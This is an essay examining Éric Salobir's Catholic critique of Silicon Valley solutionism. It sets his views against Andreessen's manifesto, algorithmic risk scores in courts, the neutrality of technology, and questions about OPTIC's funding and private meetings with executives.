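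Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), published three years after Salobir's book, is the fullest statement of the view that Salobir attacks. Andreessen declares that there is no material problem, whether nature or technology created it, "that cannot be solved with more technology". His examples include the Green Revolution, which inventors produced in response to starvation, and electric light, which they produced in response to darkness. He wants artificial intelligence to develop as fast as possible because he says it will save lives, and he regards preventable deaths caused by slowing it down as a form of murder. His list of enemy ideas includes "tech ethics", which is more or less Salobir's occupation. He also calls artificial intelligence "our Philosopher's Stone". Salobir had already made fun of the belief that Silicon Valley possesses one.

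In answer to the argument about responsibility, Andreessen grants that decision-making machines take some choices away from us, but he thinks the abundance they create gives us far more freedom in return, including room for religion and politics. This is plainly true for many people. A woman who no longer spends her days carrying water, for example, has more of her life to decide about. His argument is less convincing when the machine decides whether she gets a loan or a visa.

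Andreessen's history leaves out the politics. Smallpox is a good test because it ought to be one of technology's clearest victories. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but people went on dying of the disease for another 180 years. It disappeared after the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign in 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union supported during the Cold War. Eradication required both a vaccine and an organised effort to distribute it. Andreessen comes close to making the same point about nuclear power when he writes that America can build the reactors it failed to build in the 1970s "anytime we decide we want to".

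In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz openly sought political help in "The Little Tech Agenda". They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support politicians of either party who would help them. Turner had noticed years earlier that presenting itself as the future gives a company a good argument against regulation, since nobody wants to regulate the future, though he believes that much of the industry sincerely wants to save the world.

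Hardly anyone defends the belief that *every* human problem has a technical solution. Andreessen limits his claim to material problems and says he is not a utopian. Salobir can fairly criticise the habit of looking for a technical solution first and treating politics as an obstacle. This habit is common and does real damage in a place like Atherton, but it is much less extreme than worshipping a golden calf.

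### Proofs and diagnoses

The book predates some of AI's successes. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, and by 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Microsoft AI reported in "The Path to Medical Superintelligence" (June 2025) that its system had correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of very hard cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 20%, but they had to work without reference materials.

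These results are strong evidence that machines can do such work, which Salobir had not denied. Proofs and diagnoses are either right or wrong, but the poverty in Santa Clara County has no single correct solution, because people there disagree about what they owe each other and who should pay.

Medicine is a harder case for Salobir, who wants machines to advise and human beings to decide. If the machine is right much more often than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it will often harm the patient. A hospital might reasonably tell its doctors to accept the machine's diagnosis unless they can point to a specific mistake. Deferring to the machine on an individual diagnosis would then be responsible, though human beings would still be responsible for choosing the system and checking its failures, and the patient would still have to decide whether the treatment was worth having.

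Technology can also help with some political problems. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI system draft statements that people who disagreed about British political questions might all accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Salobir, who hopes in his book that artificial intelligence will promote a worldwide democracy, might well welcome this result. But the system did not replace politics, since the participants still had to argue and vote.

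Most of his case doesn't depend on belief in God. Turner reaches the same political conclusion without appealing to God, and an atheist who would go to prison for free speech has a sense of the sacred as Salobir defines it. The golden calf argument does depend on that belief, because calling something an idol implies that people owe their worship to someone else. An atheist can reply that no one else will save us, and that human beings have only ever had tools and institutions to save themselves with.

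## Why he says he is not against technology, and the doubts this raises

In *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, Salobir calls himself a technophile and a bit too much of a geek, and describes new technologies as one of the finest achievements of the human mind, not Darth Vader's Death Star. He hopes that artificial intelligence will direct resources to where people need them, open up education and speed up medical research. On the Purpose Nation podcast, he said that it will probably cure many diseases when combined with biotechnology. When asked what excited him most and what worried him most, he answered "artificial intelligence" to both questions.

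### How far this is from solutionism

On the morning Salobir recorded the podcast, someone sent him a video about artificial intelligence and commented that it was scary. He thought about 90% of the video was good news and 10% was about dangers, and replied that he saw "part of the solution". He wants people in the Church especially to see technology as "more part of the solution than part of the problem".

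Salobir's claim that technology does more good than harm sounds close to the solutionism he attacks, but solutionists believe that nothing besides technology is needed. A town can be much better off for having a railway and still need a council to decide where the line should run.

Salobir is optimistic about technology on the condition that people do not merely submit to it. This condition makes his optimism hard to refute, because whenever a technology turns out badly he can say that people submitted to it. To make a definite claim, he has to explain how to tell when people have submitted to a particular technology.

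### Judges and risk scores

Salobir's test is whether a machine strengthens human judgement or replaces it. Bergeret finds the contrast between "empowerment" and "replacement" on page 120 of the book, in a discussion of work. An employer can give workers a machine that assists them, or treat them as parts to swap for something cheaper.

On the podcast, Salobir applied the test to criminal justice. Artificial intelligence could help judges and lawyers ask the right questions and find the truth more efficiently. It could also replace the judge, and he thinks the court would then be doing a different job. In a "justice of consequences", people go to jail because they have done something bad. In a "justice of correlation", they go to jail because their ethnic, religious or other background puts them in a group thought likely to offend.

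The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already ruled on a similar complaint. Eric Loomis had been sentenced to six years in prison, and he objected that the judge had consulted a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending and whose workings are a trade secret. In 2016 the court upheld the sentence but ruled that such a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must be warned that it identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Salobir would presumably set about the same limits.

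His contrast works less well for bail. Since 2017, judges in New Jersey have used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whom to release before trial. It uses nine facts, mostly about the defendant's criminal record, to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. It doesn't use ethnicity or religion, though a criminal record partly reflects where the police look for crime. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by more than 40% between 2015 and 2018, but the reform that introduced the tool also nearly abolished cash bail, so the drop can't all be attributed to the tool.

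Defendants awaiting trial are legally innocent, so courts can't yet jail them as punishment, and judges have always had to consider risk. A judge who distrusts young men without jobs is also relying on correlation, and doesn't have to disclose how they weigh those factors.

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether such a tool strengthens judgement by giving judges its assessment in some cases, chosen at random, and withholding it in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that seeing the assessment did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that decisions by the algorithm alone would have been worse. In that county, at least, Salobir was right to be wary of replacing the judge, but the experiment did not support the hope that the tool would improve judges' decisions.

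The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. The distinction is weak when an official approves whatever the machine suggests, because the machine then replaces the judgement it is supposed to support.

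### Whether a tool can be neutral

On page 17 of the book, Salobir writes that new technologies are "neither benevolent nor malevolent". He says they are tools and servants, and become masters only if we choose to be their slaves. On the podcast, probably two years earlier, he had called the neutrality of technology "a dream" from which everybody had woken up. The two remarks seem to contradict each other, since people who believe technology is neutral usually say the same thing he says on page 17.

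The two statements are compatible if he means different things by them. On page 17 he is arguing against the idea that an invisible hand drives progress, so his point is that technology has no will of its own. On the podcast he was talking about the purposes that people build into it. A speed bump, for example, is there because someone wanted drivers to slow down. The book supports this reading, because a few pages later Salobir promises to discuss the intentions, hidden or not, behind lines of code. According to Bergeret, Salobir says in later chapters that the "black boxes" of artificial intelligence reflect their designers' values.

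Pope Leo XIV agrees that the technology is not neutral. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Stop AI* quotes a line from his encyclical of May 2026, "we cannot consider AI to be morally neutral". The pope also warns against letting an algorithm decide who is worthy when nobody is responsible for the judgment, a worry close to Salobir's about the courts.

The word "choose" on page 17 is harder to defend. If designers build an app to hold people's attention, its users may serve the designers' purpose without having chosen to. Salobir asks whether people who trade their data for convenience are choosing "voluntary servitude", but that phrase puts most of the blame on users.

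His claim that a complex device has more built-in purpose than a hammer also needs correcting. A park bench with an armrest in the middle is hardly more complex than a hammer, yet it stops homeless people from lying down. A laptop is far more complex and can serve almost any purpose. Systems that learn from data can also behave in ways nobody intended, and asking what their makers intended won't reveal this.

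As technology becomes more complex, the number of decisions that the user cannot see tends to grow. This is enough to support Salobir's practical conclusion that the rest of society should talk to developers early. He says that the Church cannot keep silent while companies build something and only then tell them "Boo, that's bad".

### Talking behind closed doors

Salobir mostly talks with technology executives in private. He told Heilweil in 2019 that running a technology company is "super tricky", because people blame the chief executive if something goes wrong and nobody congratulates them if it goes well. Executives therefore need somewhere to talk off the record. According to Cassini, some also feared that being seen with a Catholic priest would involve their companies. Salobir arranged for several of them to meet Pope Francis, and explained the secrecy by saying that discussions need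 calm to be effective.

He brings his religious tradition to these talks as a proposal, and sometimes leaves God out of the conversation. He said on the podcast that one reason for the talks is that software forces people to be explicit. A clerk can say "it's different each time", but a program needs a yes or a no, so writing one exposes moral disagreements that people had been able to ignore.

Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, attended one of the meetings in 2019. He told Heilweil that participants discussed whether artificial intelligence would centralise power or democratise it, and that the relationship benefited both sides, since technologists could think about their work in a new way. His testimony is useful evidence of what participants thought, but it doesn't cover what their companies did afterwards. Secrecy makes that very hard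 to check, and outsiders would have no way of knowing whether any company had dropped a harmful product after one of these meetings.

Such contacts are no longer unusual. Father Brendan McGuire, a former Silicon Valley executive, says in the National Catholic Register's *Catholic Entrepreneur* (June 2026) that Anthropic has been holding monthly conversations with Church experts.

Salobir told Heilweil that John the Baptist inspires him as "the one who connects". The choice is odd, because John called the people who came to hear him a brood of vipers and went to prison for publicly rebuking King Herod. In the book, Salobir writes that prophets denounce the present, and he compares them with today's whistleblowers. It is difficult to be both a mediator and a whistleblower with the same company, because executives will not confide in someone who may denounce them.

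### "Don't slow down"

When the podcast's host remarked that the Church is not known for moving fast, Salobir answered that it moves prudently and should continue to. Companies rushing for market share can miss the point, he said, because they don't spend enough time thinking. But he summed up OPTIC's approach as "don't slow down, but put some resources in parallel to think".

Salobir wants theologians and philosophers to take their time, so their thinking is likely to take longer than building the product in many cases. When it does, they will finish after the product is already in use.

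Some heads of AI laboratories now go further than Salobir did. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Salobir had met by 2018, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios ("AI leaders beg", December 2026). In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed mandatory outside testing and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

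Salobir, now a commissioner of AI for Good, does not seem to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 whether he still opposes slowing down. His argument does not require him to oppose it. He did not explain in 2018 why a slower pace would be harmful, and waiting two or three months for testing would give the parallel thinking a chance to catch up. "Don't slow down" seems intended more to reassure an industry he wanted to talk to than to state a principle.

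### Donors and friends

In July 2018 Cassini reported that the names of OPTIC's funders were not public. Prince Nikolaus of Liechtenstein chaired its foundation, and only two board members agreed to be named. They were Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn, and Carlo d'Asaro Biondo, who ran Google's partnerships in Europe and served as a link between Google and the Vatican. In his book's dedication, Salobir calls all three men "mentors and accomplices", along with James Manyika, who then chaired McKinsey's research institute and has since become a senior executive at Google.

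Salobir answered that OPTIC did not want to give the impression that its research depended on private interests, and that people helped in a personal capacity. This is a weak defence, because withholding the names invites suspicion, and publishing them would let others judge whether the research was independent. A personal gift from someone with a fortune in technology can also influence an organisation as much as a gift from a company.

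The answer also covers only part of OPTIC's work. On the podcast, Salobir called the big technology companies behind the Vatican hackathon "our sponsors" and said that Salesforce alone had sent ten mentors. Sponsoring a student competition is not scandalous, but OPTIC also helps policymakers assess the impact of technologies, according to *Éric Salobir*, a 2023 biography from Les Rencontres Économiques. A legislator who takes its advice has good reason to ask who funds OPTIC. Its finances may well have changed since 2018.

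None of this shows that money has shaped his opinions, and his book contains much that his friends in California would dislike. The milder worry is that his fondness for people in the industry affects how he sees it. Father Frédéric Louzeau, a research director at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris who had worked with OPTIC, told Cassini that Salobir's optimism was interesting but deserved to be questioned.

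Salobir says that he refuses to demonise anyone. In the book he writes that he detests the acronym GAFAM (for Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft), which he thinks people now use as they once used names for the devil. He objects that some of these companies depend much more than others on users' attention and data. This is a fair point, and Camosy (2026) makes a similar one about the people who work in the industry. *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* argues that transhumanism has a foothold there but that many at the AI laboratories share the Church's vision of the human being.

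His explanation that people do wrong because their vision of technology is incomplete is less convincing. In the book he quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said that the creators of social networks understood their addictive effects perfectly well "and we did it anyway". They understood enough to know they were doing harm, just as Augustine knew that stealing the pears was wrong. Salobir could refuse to call Parker a devil and still say that Parker knowingly did harm.

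Opponents of technology as such would reject his whole approach. One of them, the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre, hosts a copy of Cassini's portrait on its website. The French Protestant thinker Jacques Ellul argued against this kind of optimism in *Le Bluff technologique* (1988), saying that the harmful effects of technical progress are inseparable from the good ones. If he was right, nobody can keep the hopeful 90% of that video and discard the other 10%. It is hard to name a harm inseparable from the spectacles that Alessandro della Spina taught everyone to make, but Ellul's argument is much harder to answer when applied to a social network that earns its money by holding people's attention.
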